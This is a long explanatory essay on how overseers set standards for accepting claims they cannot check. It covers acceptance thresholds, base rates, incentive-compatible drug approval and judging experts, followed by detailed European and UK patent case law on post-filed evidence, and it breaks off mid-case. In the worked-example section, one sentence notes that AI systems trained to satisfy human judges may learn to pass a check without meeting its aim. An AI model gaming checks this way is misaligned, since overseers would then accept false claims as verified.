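# Plausibility standards for accepting claims that overseers cannot directly verify

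## What a plausibility standard decides and why one is needed

A plausibility standard is a rule for how much support a claim needs to be accepted before anyone has shown it to be true. Patent offices, drug regulators and scientific journals all work under such rules, whether or not they use the name. The overseer is the person or body that must accept or refuse the claim. The claimant is the person, company or AI system that makes the claim, and usually knows more about it than the overseer does.

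Suppose a company tells a patent examiner that a new compound shrinks tumors, but has tested it only on cells in a dish. The examiner has no laboratory and cannot wait ten years for a trial in patients. She also cannot set the application aside indefinitely, because to the company that would be much like a refusal. She therefore has to decide whether to accept a claim she cannot check.

An overseer may be unable to verify a claim directly for several reasons, and it matters which one applies. Checking may cost too much. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, a statistical study of drug approval, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) put the cost of final-stage trials for a single drug at $50 million, toward the low end of the estimates they collect. The evidence may not exist yet. For example, nobody can know today whether a drug taken today will add five years of life. The overseer may have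 the evidence but lack the skill to judge it, as a juror does when two toxicologists disagree. Or the claimant may withhold the evidence to protect a trade secret or because publishing it would be dangerous.

More funding can solve the problem when a check is too expensive, but not when it would take more years than the overseer has. An overseer who lacks the skill to check a claim can bring in outside experts, but then has to decide whether to trust them. Withholding information is the claimant's own choice, so the overseer can at least try to make disclosure a condition of accepting the claim.

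### What the overseer grants

A patent office that accepts a claim grants a right to stop others from using the invention. Under the European Patent Office's *European Patent Convention* (2025), that right lasts 20 years from the filing date. A drug regulator grants access to a market. In the United States, no company may sell a new drug without an effective application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse or withdraw approval if "substantial evidence" of effectiveness is lacking, according to a Supreme Court opinion that FindLaw reproduces. A journal grants publication, which raises the authors' standing among their peers and leads readers to take the work more seriously.

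A patent examiner compares an invention with everything that was public before its filing date. If two people make the same invention independently, the right to the patent goes to whoever filed first, provided that the earlier application was published. An inventor who waits for better data therefore risks losing that right to a rival, and one who publishes data before filing can destroy the novelty of her own invention. Both rules push applicants to file early, when they have little evidence.

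Patent law also specifies whose judgment counts. The examiner must assess the application as a "skilled person" would, meaning an imagined practitioner in the field. *Person skilled in the art*, a chapter of the European Patent Office's examination guidelines, describes this practitioner as having average knowledge and ability. The skilled person knows what was common knowledge at the relevant date, has access to everything public, and can do routine experiments. For some technologies, the skilled person may be a whole research team. The examiner assumes the same level of skill when judging whether the invention was obvious and whether the application explains it well enough for someone to carry it out. In principle, the examiner's private beliefs and anything learned after the relevant date are irrelevant.

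### The acceptance threshold

An overseer who acts before anyone knows the truth will sometimes accept false claims and reject true ones. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough, because the answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. In his examples, we would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

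Some of Rudner's opponents replied that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of, say, 0.8 already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. Even if Rudner's answer fails, his opponents' reply doesn't help an overseer who has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug.

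Rudner's point has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the claim is true. Let L_wrong be the loss from accepting a false claim and L_missed the loss from refusing a true one. Accepting costs (1 − p) × L_wrong on average, and refusing costs p × L_missed. Accepting is the better choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

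p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_missed).

With equal losses the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance does nine times as much damage as a missed truth, it is 0.9.

Medicine has had the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised. A doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If L_missed replaces B and L_wrong replaces H, the two formulas are identical. The paper also reports that clinicians have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds have looked implausibly far from those that doctors act on. The rule can guide an overseer's decision given the losses, but it is a poor description of how overseers actually decide.

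### A worked example

The probability p depends on both the overseer's check and the base rate, which is the share of submitted claims that are true. If 200 of 1,000 submitted claims are true, and the check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, then 180 true claims and 80 false ones pass. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 180/260, or about 0.69. With equal losses, the overseer should accept it.

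Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result with less counting. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends the odds version, in which the odds after the check equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the pass rate of true claims divided by the pass rate of false ones. Here the odds before the check are 1 to 4 and the ratio is 9, so the odds afterward are 9 to 4.

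The same check can give very different results when the surroundings change:

| Situation | True claims passing | False claims passing | Probability that a passed claim is true | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 20%, 10% of false claims pass | 180 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Base rate 2%, 10% of false claims pass | 18 | 98 | 0.16 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Base rate 20%, 50% of false claims pass | 180 | 400 | 0.31 | 0.5 | Refuse |
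| Base rate 20%, 50% of false claims pass, acceptance revocable | 180 | 400 | 0.31 | 0.2 | Accept |

When the base rate drops to 2%, most of the claims that pass are false, even though the check is as accurate as before. The base rate can drop this way when claims become easier to produce, if the extra claims are mostly bad. The drop to 0.31 happens because claimants have learned what the check tests for and can now get half of all false claims through it, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.8. Learning to pass the check this way is a particular worry with AI systems trained to satisfy human judges.

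In the last row the overseer can revoke a mistaken acceptance, which cuts L_wrong to a quarter of L_missed. The threshold becomes 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so a claim with a probability of 0.31 passes and the claim at 0.16 still fails. An unchecked claim would have a probability of 0.2, exactly at the threshold, so the result in this row depends mostly on revocability and only a little on the check.

Revocation reduces the loss from a wrong acceptance only if someone discovers the error reasonably soon and withdrawal undoes the damage. The law treats a revoked European patent as never having had effect, but a competitor who stayed out of the market for eight years because of it does not get those years back. Similarly, withdrawing a drug does not restore the health of a patient it injured.

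### Where the base rate comes from

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the importance of the base rate widely known in science. Ioannidis argued that the chance that a published finding is true depends on the ratio of true to false relationships that a field tests, the power of its studies, and their bias. Like the worked example, his argument treats the base rate as a fact about the field, but when an overseer hands out something valuable, the base rate depends partly on the standard itself.

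Bates and colleagues show this with a small example. A company pays $10 million to run a trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to win back only $5 million of its $10 million, so it does not apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial stays the same, that company expects a profit of $40 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

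To keep such claimants out, the chance of a false claim passing, multiplied by the reward, must not exceed the cost of trying. If the reward is $1 billion and trying costs $10 million, the regulator has to hold the false-pass rate to 1% or less. The regulator can apply this rule without knowing the base rate, which the threshold formula requires and overseers seldom know. Bates and colleagues prove that the standards meeting this condition are exactly those with the best worst-case result when the mix of applicants is unknown.

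They then apply the condition to simplified versions of FDA practice, with trials costing $50 million and approval worth $10 billion. Under a rule requiring success in two independent trials, a company submitting a placebo loses $44 million on average. If one trial is enough but must meet a stricter statistical threshold, the company breaks even. If success in either of two trials is enough, it gains $444 million. The single-trial rule may now be the most relevant, since 2026 draft guidance from the US health department (HHS), *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, lists one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence first among its approaches.

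A strict standard also keeps some effective products off the market. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the model so that the regulator takes these products into account. Some fail the test by bad luck. Others never enter a trial because the expected revenue does not cover its cost, a particular danger for cheap drugs and drugs for rare diseases. Loosening the standard brings in more of these products, but also weaker ones.

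Researchers dispute how far the balance should tilt. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed both kinds of error using data on the burden of disease in the United States. Their thresholds apply to the share of ineffective drugs that pass, so they are not values of p, but they follow Rudner's logic. The standard threshold is 2.5%. They found that the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, where patients had no existing therapy, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. Bates and colleagues object that this calculation ignores who would apply under the looser rule. The objection seems right, but its force depends on how much companies know about their drugs beforehand, because a company that sincerely believes in a useless drug will apply under either rule.

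An overseer can also release the reward in stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to do so without making false claims profitable. They use a running score of the evidence whose expected value, for an ineffective product, is at most 1 no matter when the claimant chooses to stop. Such a product then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1-in-40 chance of reaching 40. If entry costs $10 million, the overseer can promise $100 million at a score of 20 and a further $200 million at 40. The expected payment to an ineffective product is at most $5 million from each promise, so the total doesn't exceed the entry fee. The permitted rewards shrink in proportion to that fee, so the scheme can offer very little when making a claim costs almost nothing.

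### Judging the claimant instead of the claim

All of this assumes that the overseer has a check to run. One who lacks the skill to weigh the evidence may still be able to weigh the people who offer it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
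- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials such as degrees
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

Experts' arguments give a layperson limited help, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and can take this as a sign of greater expertise. But the sign is unreliable, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce it too.

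Agreement among experts supports a claim only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who repeats whatever a guru believes therefore adds no support, and neither do a thousand such followers. The same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether or not the guru is right. By the same reasoning, if ten copies of an AI model share a blind spot, their agreement on a claim affected by it gives no more support than one copy's answer.

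Credentials also rest on agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts believe and do. American courts rely on something similar. Goldman notes that the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision made peer review and publication one of the criteria judges use to decide whether to admit scientific testimony.

On interests, he cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias could explain the gap, and so could the companies' choice of which drugs to study. But a layperson who knows nothing else about two reports has reason to prefer the one without drug-company funding.

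Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources. He argues that claims can become checkable with time, so a layperson who cannot judge an expert's present claim may still be able to judge past ones. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, laypeople can recognize the expertise without having it themselves. The method doesn't help a juror who cannot look up the record, or in a field so young that none of its predictions can be checked yet.

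*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) objects that using Goldman's criteria in any depth requires expertise. Judging whether two laboratories are independent, for instance, requires knowing a good deal about how the field works. The objection is strongest for arguments and agreement, and weakest for track records with easily observed outcomes.

Philosophers are debating whether AI systems can have the kind of authority that experts have. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, hold that an AI system can be a source of such authority and may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, bases the authority of some AI systems partly on demonstrated reliability, which is close to Goldman's idea of a track record. Lange also finds the objections to deference stronger when a system is opaque.

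### Five questions for every case

Plausibility standards differ from one institution to the next mainly in how they answer these questions:

- Who carries the burden? The claimant may have to give positive reasons for belief, or the overseer may have to find a reason for doubt. The difference decides the fate of a claim with little evidence on either side.
- What kind of evidence will the overseer take: an experiment, a computer prediction, a known mechanism, the word of other experts?
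- When must the evidence exist? It may have to be there on the day of filing or by the day of the decision, or the claimant may be allowed to supply it after acceptance.
- What does acceptance give the claimant, and how does that compare with the cost of making the claim? The comparison shapes the base rate.
- Can the overseer revoke the acceptance, who has to show that it was a mistake, and how much of the harm does revocation undo? On this depends how far L_wrong, and the threshold with it, can safely fall.

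## The European Patent Office and evidence produced after filing

The examiner judges an invention as of its filing date, but the applicant usually keeps experimenting. By the time a competitor disputes the patent, often years later, the applicant may have far better data than it filed. The appeal boards of the European Patent Office (EPO) have disagreed for two decades about when this later data should count.

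Drug companies rarely wait for full data before filing, because the right to a patent goes to whoever files first. *Balancing Disclosure and Protection* (Foss-Solbrekk, Aboy and Minssen, 2026) describes how companies commonly file first for a whole family of related molecules that looks promising, before anyone knows which member is best. Small biotechnology firms have another reason to file early: they often need a patent to raise money for the experiments.

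The office fears that applicants will claim inventions they have not yet made. A single chemical formula can cover millions of compounds, so a company that guesses broadly enough may well be right about one of them. Its patent would then deter other scientists from finding out which one. The public grants a monopoly in return for a technical contribution, and a lucky guess contributes little. Applicants may also withhold data. In a dispute over the blood thinner apixaban, the generic manufacturers Sandoz and Teva alleged that large drug companies deliberately left test results out of applications to get broad protection without showing competitors which compound mattered.

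### Where later evidence enters a patent case

A technical effect is a practical result that the applicant says the invention achieves, such as killing insects or dissolving faster. Post-published evidence is evidence that was not public before the filing date and that a party submitted after that date. It can be relevant to inventive step, which requires that the invention not be obvious to the skilled person, and to sufficiency of disclosure, which requires that the application enable the skilled person to carry out the invention.

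The office usually tests inventive step in five stages, which the EPO's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 23 March 2023* (2023) lists. The examiner:

1. picks the closest earlier technology, known as the closest prior art
2. identifies how the claimed invention differs from it
3. determines what technical effect the difference produces
4. frames the problem as that of achieving this effect
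5. asks whether a skilled person would have arrived at the claimed solution.

The applicant has to prove the effect in the third stage, and the outcome determines which problem the invention is taken to solve. Suppose a new tablet differs from an old one in a single ingredient, and the applicant says it dissolves faster. If the examiner accepts this, the problem is how to make a tablet dissolve faster, and the new ingredient may be a clever answer. If the examiner doesn't, the problem is only how to make another tablet, and the new ingredient is probably an obvious way to do that.

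The European Patent Office measures the effect against the closest prior art, which the applicant may not know about when filing. An opponent may find it years later, and the applicant then has to prove an advantage over something it never tested.

When the effect is part of the claim, the question falls under sufficiency. The main example is a second medical use claim, which covers a known substance for treating a new disease. The treatment is part of the claimed invention, so an application that gives no reason to believe the treatment works has not disclosed the invention.

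### Five decisions that pulled in different directions

In *AgrEvo* (T 939/92), the applicant claimed a class of compounds as weedkillers but had test data for only some of them. It argued that they all worked and, as a fallback, that picking them out of an unlimited number of possibilities was inventive even if the choice was arbitrary. The board rejected both arguments, holding that a selection of compounds needs a technical effect to justify it and that substantially all of the compounds must have that effect. The board did not object to late evidence as such. *One year after G 2/21*, an article in epi Information, the journal of the institute of European patent attorneys, notes that the applicant had "ample opportunity" to provide more results and that the board would have accepted them.

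*Salk* (T 609/02), decided in October 2004, was stricter. The patent described a method for finding hormones that act on AP-1, a protein linked to certain diseases. The owner also claimed the use of those hormones as treatments, but gave no evidence that any of them worked. Later publications identified such hormones and showed that they affected processes controlled by AP-1. The owner argued that the later researchers had only followed the patent's instructions. The board replied that accepting this would mean granting a patent for an invention made after the filing date. A laboratory test could be enough, without trials in patients, if it showed the compound acting directly on a mechanism specifically involved in the disease.

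*Johns Hopkins* (T 1329/04), decided in June 2005, concerned a protein called GDF-9. The applicant assigned it to the TGF-beta family of growth factors and suggested functions for it based on what other members did. But GDF-9 lacked a structural feature typical of the family, seven cysteine building blocks with a particular spacing, and the application contained no data on what the protein did. A later publication confirmed that GDF-9 was a growth factor. The board still ruled against the applicant, holding that later evidence could support an application but could not be "the sole basis" for concluding that the applicant had solved the problem.

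In *Ipsen* (T 578/06), decided in June 2011, the applicant claimed a new therapeutic use for somatostatin, a known hormone. The application had no experimental data, and the examiners thought the experiments submitted later used unsuitable methods. They refused the application for lack of inventive step. The board disagreed, holding that European patent law requires no experimental proof and that the examiners had given no good reason to doubt that somatostatin would work. Because they had not, the applicant could rely on its later evidence.

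The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb lost the dasatinib case (T 488/16), decided in February 2017. Its application covered millions of compounds that supposedly inhibited protein tyrosine kinases, a group of enzymes involved in cancer. As evidence, it stated that the compounds in the examples had been tested and "have shown activity", without giving figures or specifying which compound inhibited which enzyme. The company later narrowed the patent to one compound, dasatinib, and pointed to publications showing its strong anti-tumor activity. The board refused to consider them. It thought it inherently unlikely that most of such a varied collection would work, in effect judging the base rate to be low. Narrowing the claim to dasatinib did not help, because the application gave no specific reason to expect dasatinib to work either.

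### The two rules

Lawyers sort these and similar decisions under two rules. Under ab initio plausibility, later evidence counts only if the application gave positive reason to believe in the effect. *Salk*, *Johns Hopkins* and the dasatinib decision follow this rule. Under ab initio implausibility, later evidence counts unless the skilled person had reason to doubt the effect at filing, as in *Ipsen*. A smaller third group rejected any plausibility threshold. In T 31/18, for example, the board required only that the effect be mentioned in the application or derivable from it, because applicants cannot run experiments against prior art they have not seen.

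The two main rules often lead to the same result. *Johns Hopkins* could have been decided the same way under either, because the unusual structure of GDF-9 gave a skilled person a reason for doubt. But when the application gives no reason to believe the claim and the field gives no reason to doubt it, the applicant loses under the first rule and wins under the second.

Even under the lenient rule, a vague statement may count for less than a precise one. In T 2015/20, the applicant stated that the drug aclidinium worked best against asthma and another lung disease when inhaled at a dose of about 400 micrograms. The board treated this as a technical contribution, partly because it was specific enough to disprove. A statement that some compounds "have shown activity" is much harder to disprove.

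### The insecticide case

The conflict reached the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles points of law for the other boards, in case G 2/21. The patent belonged to Sumitomo Chemical and covered mixtures of the known insecticide thiamethoxam with compounds from another known class of insecticides. Sumitomo said the mixtures were synergistic, meaning they killed more insects than the two ingredients' separate effects would predict.

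Both sides accepted the usual test for synergy, Colby's equation. If one ingredient alone kills X% of the insects and the other alone kills Y%, the expected death rate for the mixture is

X + Y − XY/100.

If the two ingredients alone kill 40% and 50%, for instance, the expected rate for the mixture is 70%, because the second ingredient should kill half of the 60% that survive the first. A mixture that kills 85% is synergistic, while one that kills 60% is worse than expected.

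The application contained synergy data for two species of moth. Syngenta, which opposed the patent, submitted its own later experiments showing that the synergy against those species did not extend to everything claimed. Sumitomo answered with later data on a third moth, *Chilo suppressalis*, which the application had listed among the pests. The board hearing the case concluded that the patent would survive if Sumitomo's new data counted and would fail if they did not. In October 2021 it asked the Enlarged Board three questions:

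- Must a board disregard post-published evidence when it is the only proof of the effect?
- If so, can the evidence still count when the skilled person would have found the effect plausible at filing?
- Or can it count when the skilled person would have had no reason to find the effect implausible?

Twenty-one outside parties submitted comments. Several, including Bayer and two bodies representing patent attorneys, pointed out that European patent law allows witness testimony and expert opinions, which are normally produced only after filing. Bayer also argued that if Syngenta could use later experiments to raise doubts, fairness required that Sumitomo be able to answer with its own.

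Syngenta first replied that it was unfair to grant a monopoly on a mere allegation when the only proof came years later. Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, wanted to exclude later evidence of the effect more broadly, so that competitors could tell from the start what a patent was based on. Syngenta eventually conceded that a board cannot simply ignore decisive evidence, and then focused on the second question, arguing that the effect had to be credible from the application itself.

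Sumitomo defended the third option by arguing that someone who claims a product may not know from the beginning which effect matters, because that depends on prior art that usually comes up later. Someone who claims a new medical use does know, and can support the effect in the application. Syngenta objected that the lenient rule would let a company turn anything in its application into an invention after the fact. The drug maker Fresenius Kabi added that the burden on opponents would be almost impossible to meet.

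Sumitomo's argument is persuasive when an opponent produces unexpected prior art. It is weaker when the applicant has presented the effect as the point of its invention, as Sumitomo did with synergy, because the applicant can test that effect.

### The answer in G 2/21

In March 2023, the Enlarged Board answered the first question, ruling that boards may not disregard evidence solely because it appeared after filing. The Board based this ruling on the principle of free evaluation of evidence, which lets judges weigh everything properly submitted and reach their own conclusion, without fixed rules about which kinds of evidence are convincing. Judges must still reason logically and explain their decision. Excluding decisive evidence on principle would also deny a party its right to be heard.

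The referring board had asked the other two questions only in case the answer to the first was yes, but the Enlarged Board gave guidance anyway. An applicant may rely on an effect if the skilled person, using common general knowledge and the original application, would derive it as "encompassed by the technical teaching and embodied by the same originally disclosed invention". The effect must not change the nature of the invention.

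This leaves two things to establish: whether the effect exists, and what the skilled person would have understood from the application on the filing date. Later experiments can show the first, but the blog Just Patent Law (2023) observed that later evidence will often be of limited value on the second. A company can therefore prove that its invention works as promised and still be unable to rely on that fact. A board may also refuse on procedural grounds to consider an effect that the patent owner asserts too late, as Just Patent Law's *T 0228/23* (2025) reported.

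The Enlarged Board called plausibility a "generic catchword" and denied that it was a separate legal requirement. It also reviewed earlier decisions from both camps and was satisfied that its own test would have produced the same outcomes. The test was supposed to resolve the conflict between the camps, but if every earlier decision was compatible with it, boards in both could reasonably carry on as before. The Enlarged Board acknowledged that some of its criteria were abstract and left their application to the facts of each case.

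### Why later evidence counts for less under sufficiency

The three questions concerned only inventive step, but the Enlarged Board added that later evidence has a "much narrower" role under sufficiency. An applicant who claims a therapeutic effect must provide proof of it in the application, particularly if the skilled person would not otherwise find the effect credible. Later evidence cannot make up for missing proof.

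The reasoning follows *Salk*. In a second medical use claim, the substance is already known, so the new use is all the applicant contributes. If later evidence alone could prove that use, companies could claim a known drug for every disease they could think of and wait to see which uses worked.

The application does not need clinical results, but its experiments must suit the disease. In T 1685/10, the patent owner claimed that a class of compounds called RAS-inhibitors could prevent or treat stroke. The board found it inadequate that the owner had tested an inappropriate compound on heart muscle cells, which are not the cells that a stroke damages. The law firm Boehmert & Boehmert (2024) lists five decisions after G 2/21 in which boards refused to apply the more generous approach to sufficiency. In a sixth, T 1796/22, the board accepted later documents only as additional support for experiments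 already in the application.

Foss-Solbrekk and colleagues find the result questionable. A patent on a new compound covers every use of it, yet now requires less evidence than a second medical use patent, which covers only one use of an old compound. Giving the public a new compound seems a weak justification on its own for the lower standard, because in *AgrEvo* the board held that merely making more compounds is not a technical contribution.

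### How the boards have applied the test

In July 2023, the referring board upheld Sumitomo's patent in its final decision in T 116/18. James (2023), in *G 2/21 applied by the referring EPO Technical Board*, explains how the board understood the two parts of the test. An effect is "encompassed" if the broadest teaching of the application conceptually includes it. It is "embodied" unless the skilled person would have had "legitimate reason to doubt" that the claimed invention could achieve it. The application needs neither experimental proof nor an explicit statement of the effect.

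Syngenta argued against Sumitomo that if the synergy was surprising, the skilled person must have had reason to doubt it, and if it was not surprising, the mixture was obvious. According to J Kemp's *G2/21 And Post-filed Data* (2026), a patent firm's review of three years of decisions, the board answered that surprise alone is not a legitimate reason for doubt. The skilled person might have such a reason if, for example, the effect could not be reconciled with common general knowledge. This is close to ab initio implausibility, though the board did not use that term.

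Sumitomo's case was more than a guess, however. According to an account of the decision on the legal site Mondaq, the application already described a similar mixture that worked synergistically against the third moth, with one ingredient the same and the other similar in structure. The board also observed that Syngenta had offered no evidence that the claimed mixtures would fail.

A different board heard T 852/20, about the melanoma drug vemurafenib, on the day that the referring board issued its decision. The patent covered one crystalline form of the drug, form 1, and the prior art disclosed another, form 2. According to EIP's *EPO Board of Appeal applies the G2/21 test for post-published evidence* (2024), both sides accepted that form 1 had better properties. But the application recommended a noncrystalline form because it was more soluble and the body absorbed it better. Nothing in the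 application suggested that form 1 was better than form 2, so the board disregarded the improvement even though neither side disputed it. The board treated form 1 as a mere alternative and found that the patent lacked an inventive step.

In T 840/22, the board allowed the patent owner to rely on improved corrosion resistance over the prior art. The invention was a coated metal with good corrosion resistance. The application presented two coating structures as equally preferred, and the owner kept only one. The board remarked that chemical patents regularly develop this way, as applicants give up the parts of a claim that do not show the effect they need. The decision is compatible with T 852/20 because corrosion resistance was already a purpose of the coating in the application, whereas the vemurafenib application in T 852/20 directed readers away from crystalline forms.

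Other decisions are harder to reconcile. The table draws on J A Kemp's review and on D Young & Co's *G 2/21 and the admittance of post-filed data for inventive step*, which compares the two decisions about storage.

| Decision | Invention | Effect in the later data | Counted? | Board's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T 1989/19 | Inhaled drug powder | Better storage stability | Yes | Stable particles are essential for inhalation |
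| T 1847/23 | Injectable drug, maropitant | Better storage stability | No | Cold storage was not a common concern for this drug |
| T 1525/19 | Two diabetes drugs at set doses | Synergy | Yes | The difference was one of intensity |
| T 314/20 | The same two diabetes drugs | Synergy | No | The application did not favor this pair over others |
| T 1994/22 | One crystalline form of selexipag | Better stability in light | No | A general reference to "high quality" was too vague |

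The facts explain some of the differences. In T 1525/19 the application had data only on the pair that the owner eventually claimed, while in T 314/20 it had data on several pairs, with none clearly preferred. J A Kemp still finds the reasoning in the two decisions hard to reconcile. A patent can also survive without the later data, as in T 1847/23, where the board found the formula inventive for another reason.

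Opponents can use later data too, as Syngenta did. A review of 2025 antibody decisions on Mondaq cites T 2552/22 as an example and predicts that both sides will submit more such evidence. Allowing opponents to use later data gives some protection against speculative patents, because an effect that an applicant asserts without proof can fail when someone tests it. But a competitor has to be willing to pay for the experiments.

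In January 2026, the board in T 655/24 openly disagreed with some other boards. The case concerned an antibody with altered building blocks in its Fc region, the part through which it triggers other immune responses. The patent owner said that an additional change, at position 265, reduced these responses further. The board held that an application showing an effect does not automatically cover an improvement of that effect. It criticized T 840/22, T 1989/19 and a third decision, T 2716/19, for letting applicants file on a well-known effect and supply the inventive improvement afterward. Just Patent Law's *T 0655/24* (2026) reproduces the central passages.

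The disagreement did not decide the case, because the board found that the application had credibly disclosed the improvement and upheld the patent without needing the later data. Just Patent Law still calls the approach very strict. The article asks why an applicant whose molecule scores well should have to compare it with prior art before filing, and which prior art the applicant should use.

The board in T 1994/22 treated an improvement over the prior art differently from an improvement over other options in the same application. An applicant can compare its own options before filing, but it cannot compare its invention with prior art it has never seen. A strict rule for comparisons among the applicant's own options and a lenient one for comparisons with the prior art would meet much of the concern on each side, though the boards have not agreed on such a rule.

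### What the test settled

Foss-Solbrekk and colleagues think G 2/21 made an important difference by moving the standard for product patents toward ab initio implausibility while keeping a stricter standard for second medical uses. They see advantages in the change, because early patents can attract investment and can coordinate research, much as mining claims do, by reducing wasteful competition over the same ground. But they worry that companies will patent untested hypotheses and look for evidence only if someone objects. They suggest that a minimum amount of data at filing might be appropriate for every kind of patent. They also cite critics of strict standards, who ask why a patent should be invalid if the invention works and the inventor has explained how to make it.

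The main evidence cited from national courts is the apixaban litigation. The patent application contained no test data for apixaban and listed it in one passage as one of 74 compounds. Appeal courts in Norway and Sweden, a trial court in the Netherlands and the Swiss Federal Patent Court upheld the drug's protection, while English courts kept to their own stricter test and revoked it. Spain's Supreme Court, which also ruled for the patent owner, read G 2/21 in April 2025 as closer to the ab initio implausibility standard.

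These courts agreed more on the result than on the rule. The Norwegian court said that G 2/21 had not changed how it assessed plausibility, and J A Kemp reports that Swiss courts have rejected ab initio implausibility. T 852/20 is also evidence against a general shift, because the board refused to consider an effect that nobody doubted.

Others hold that the decision changed or settled very little. The blog IPKat (2023) took this view days after the ruling and described the central question as what a skilled person would understand from the application. Reddie & Grose's *An overview of Technical Board of Appeal decisions since G2/21* (2024) examined about ten other decisions and found that most still required some positive support in the application. The firm considered T 116/18 an outlier and saw no consistent approach. epi Information reviewed many of the same decisions but described the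 boards' approach as "almost homogeneous".

The disagreement is partly about what those early decisions can show. As epi Information points out, in six cases where boards accepted later evidence, no board expressed doubt about the effect. Such easy cases would be decided the same way under either rule, so they are weak evidence of agreement.

Marcus Müller also denied that there was a true divergence, telling the boards' own conference in November 2024 that differences in the facts explained the apparent inconsistencies (Lacy and Bartolini, 2024, *Notes on the EPO Boards of Appeal Case Law Conference 2024*). He also thought that a patent owner who can rely on an effect can rely on an improvement of it. The board in T 655/24 rejected that view 14 months later and named the decisions it disagreed with, which makes it much harder to argue that differences in the facts explain the inconsistencies.

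G 2/21 settled that evidence cannot be excluded solely because of its date, but how much the original application must contain remains disputed. J A Kemp notes that the office's guidelines for examiners refer to T 116/18 and that its first-instance departments seem to be taking a liberal approach. An applicant with little data therefore has a reasonable chance of obtaining a patent, but may find it much harder to keep if a competitor appeals.

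## British courts and a diabetes drug that worked but lost its protection

The European Patent Office can grant one patent for many countries, but each country's courts decide whether it is valid there. British courts generally demand more of the original application than the office does. In 2025 they ended AstraZeneca's UK patent protection for dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that clinical trials had shown to work.

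Dapagliflozin blocks SGLT2, a kidney protein that returns glucose to the blood, so more glucose leaves the body in urine. Bristol-Myers Squibb, the company that lost the dasatinib case, filed the first patent application in May 2002. The drug was authorized for sale in the United Kingdom in November 2012, and AstraZeneca acquired the patent in 2014. Doctors now use the drug for chronic heart failure and chronic kidney disease as well as diabetes, according to A&O Shearman's *AstraZeneca refused interim injunction on SPC for blockbuster diabetes treatment against Glenmark*.

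The patent expired in May 2023, but AstraZeneca also held supplementary protection certificates, which extend the protection of an approved drug. These ran until May 2028 and depended on the patent having been valid. The judge in the High Court's *Generics, Teva & Glenmark v AstraZeneca* (2025) remarked that the drug's commercial success explains why generic manufacturers wanted to show that the patent was invalid.

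### A test without a result

The patent gave the structure of dapagliflozin, instructions for making it, a list of diseases it could treat and a description of a laboratory test for SGLT2 inhibition. It gave no result from that test. Both sides accepted that someone had run the test, because the description was in the past tense. But according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Generics (UK) Limited & Ors v AstraZeneca AB* (2025), the description called the tested substance only "inhibitor". That could have meant dapagliflozin or another compound that the company had used to check that the test worked.

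AstraZeneca's experts said a reader would assume that Bristol-Myers Squibb had tested dapagliflozin before filing, because drug companies do not apply for patents without data. The trial judge, Michael Tappin, called this a "bootstraps argument". The experts' assumption may well be right about Bristol-Myers Squibb, but adopting it as a rule would let applicants make a claim credible just by filing it.

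A statement that dapagliflozin had passed the test would not have been enough either. Chemists measure potency by the concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so a lower figure means a stronger compound. They generally want a drug's figure to be in the low nanomolar range or lower. An expert for the generic companies said that dapagliflozin's figure could have been in the millimolar range, roughly a million times weaker, and one of AstraZeneca's experts accepted this.

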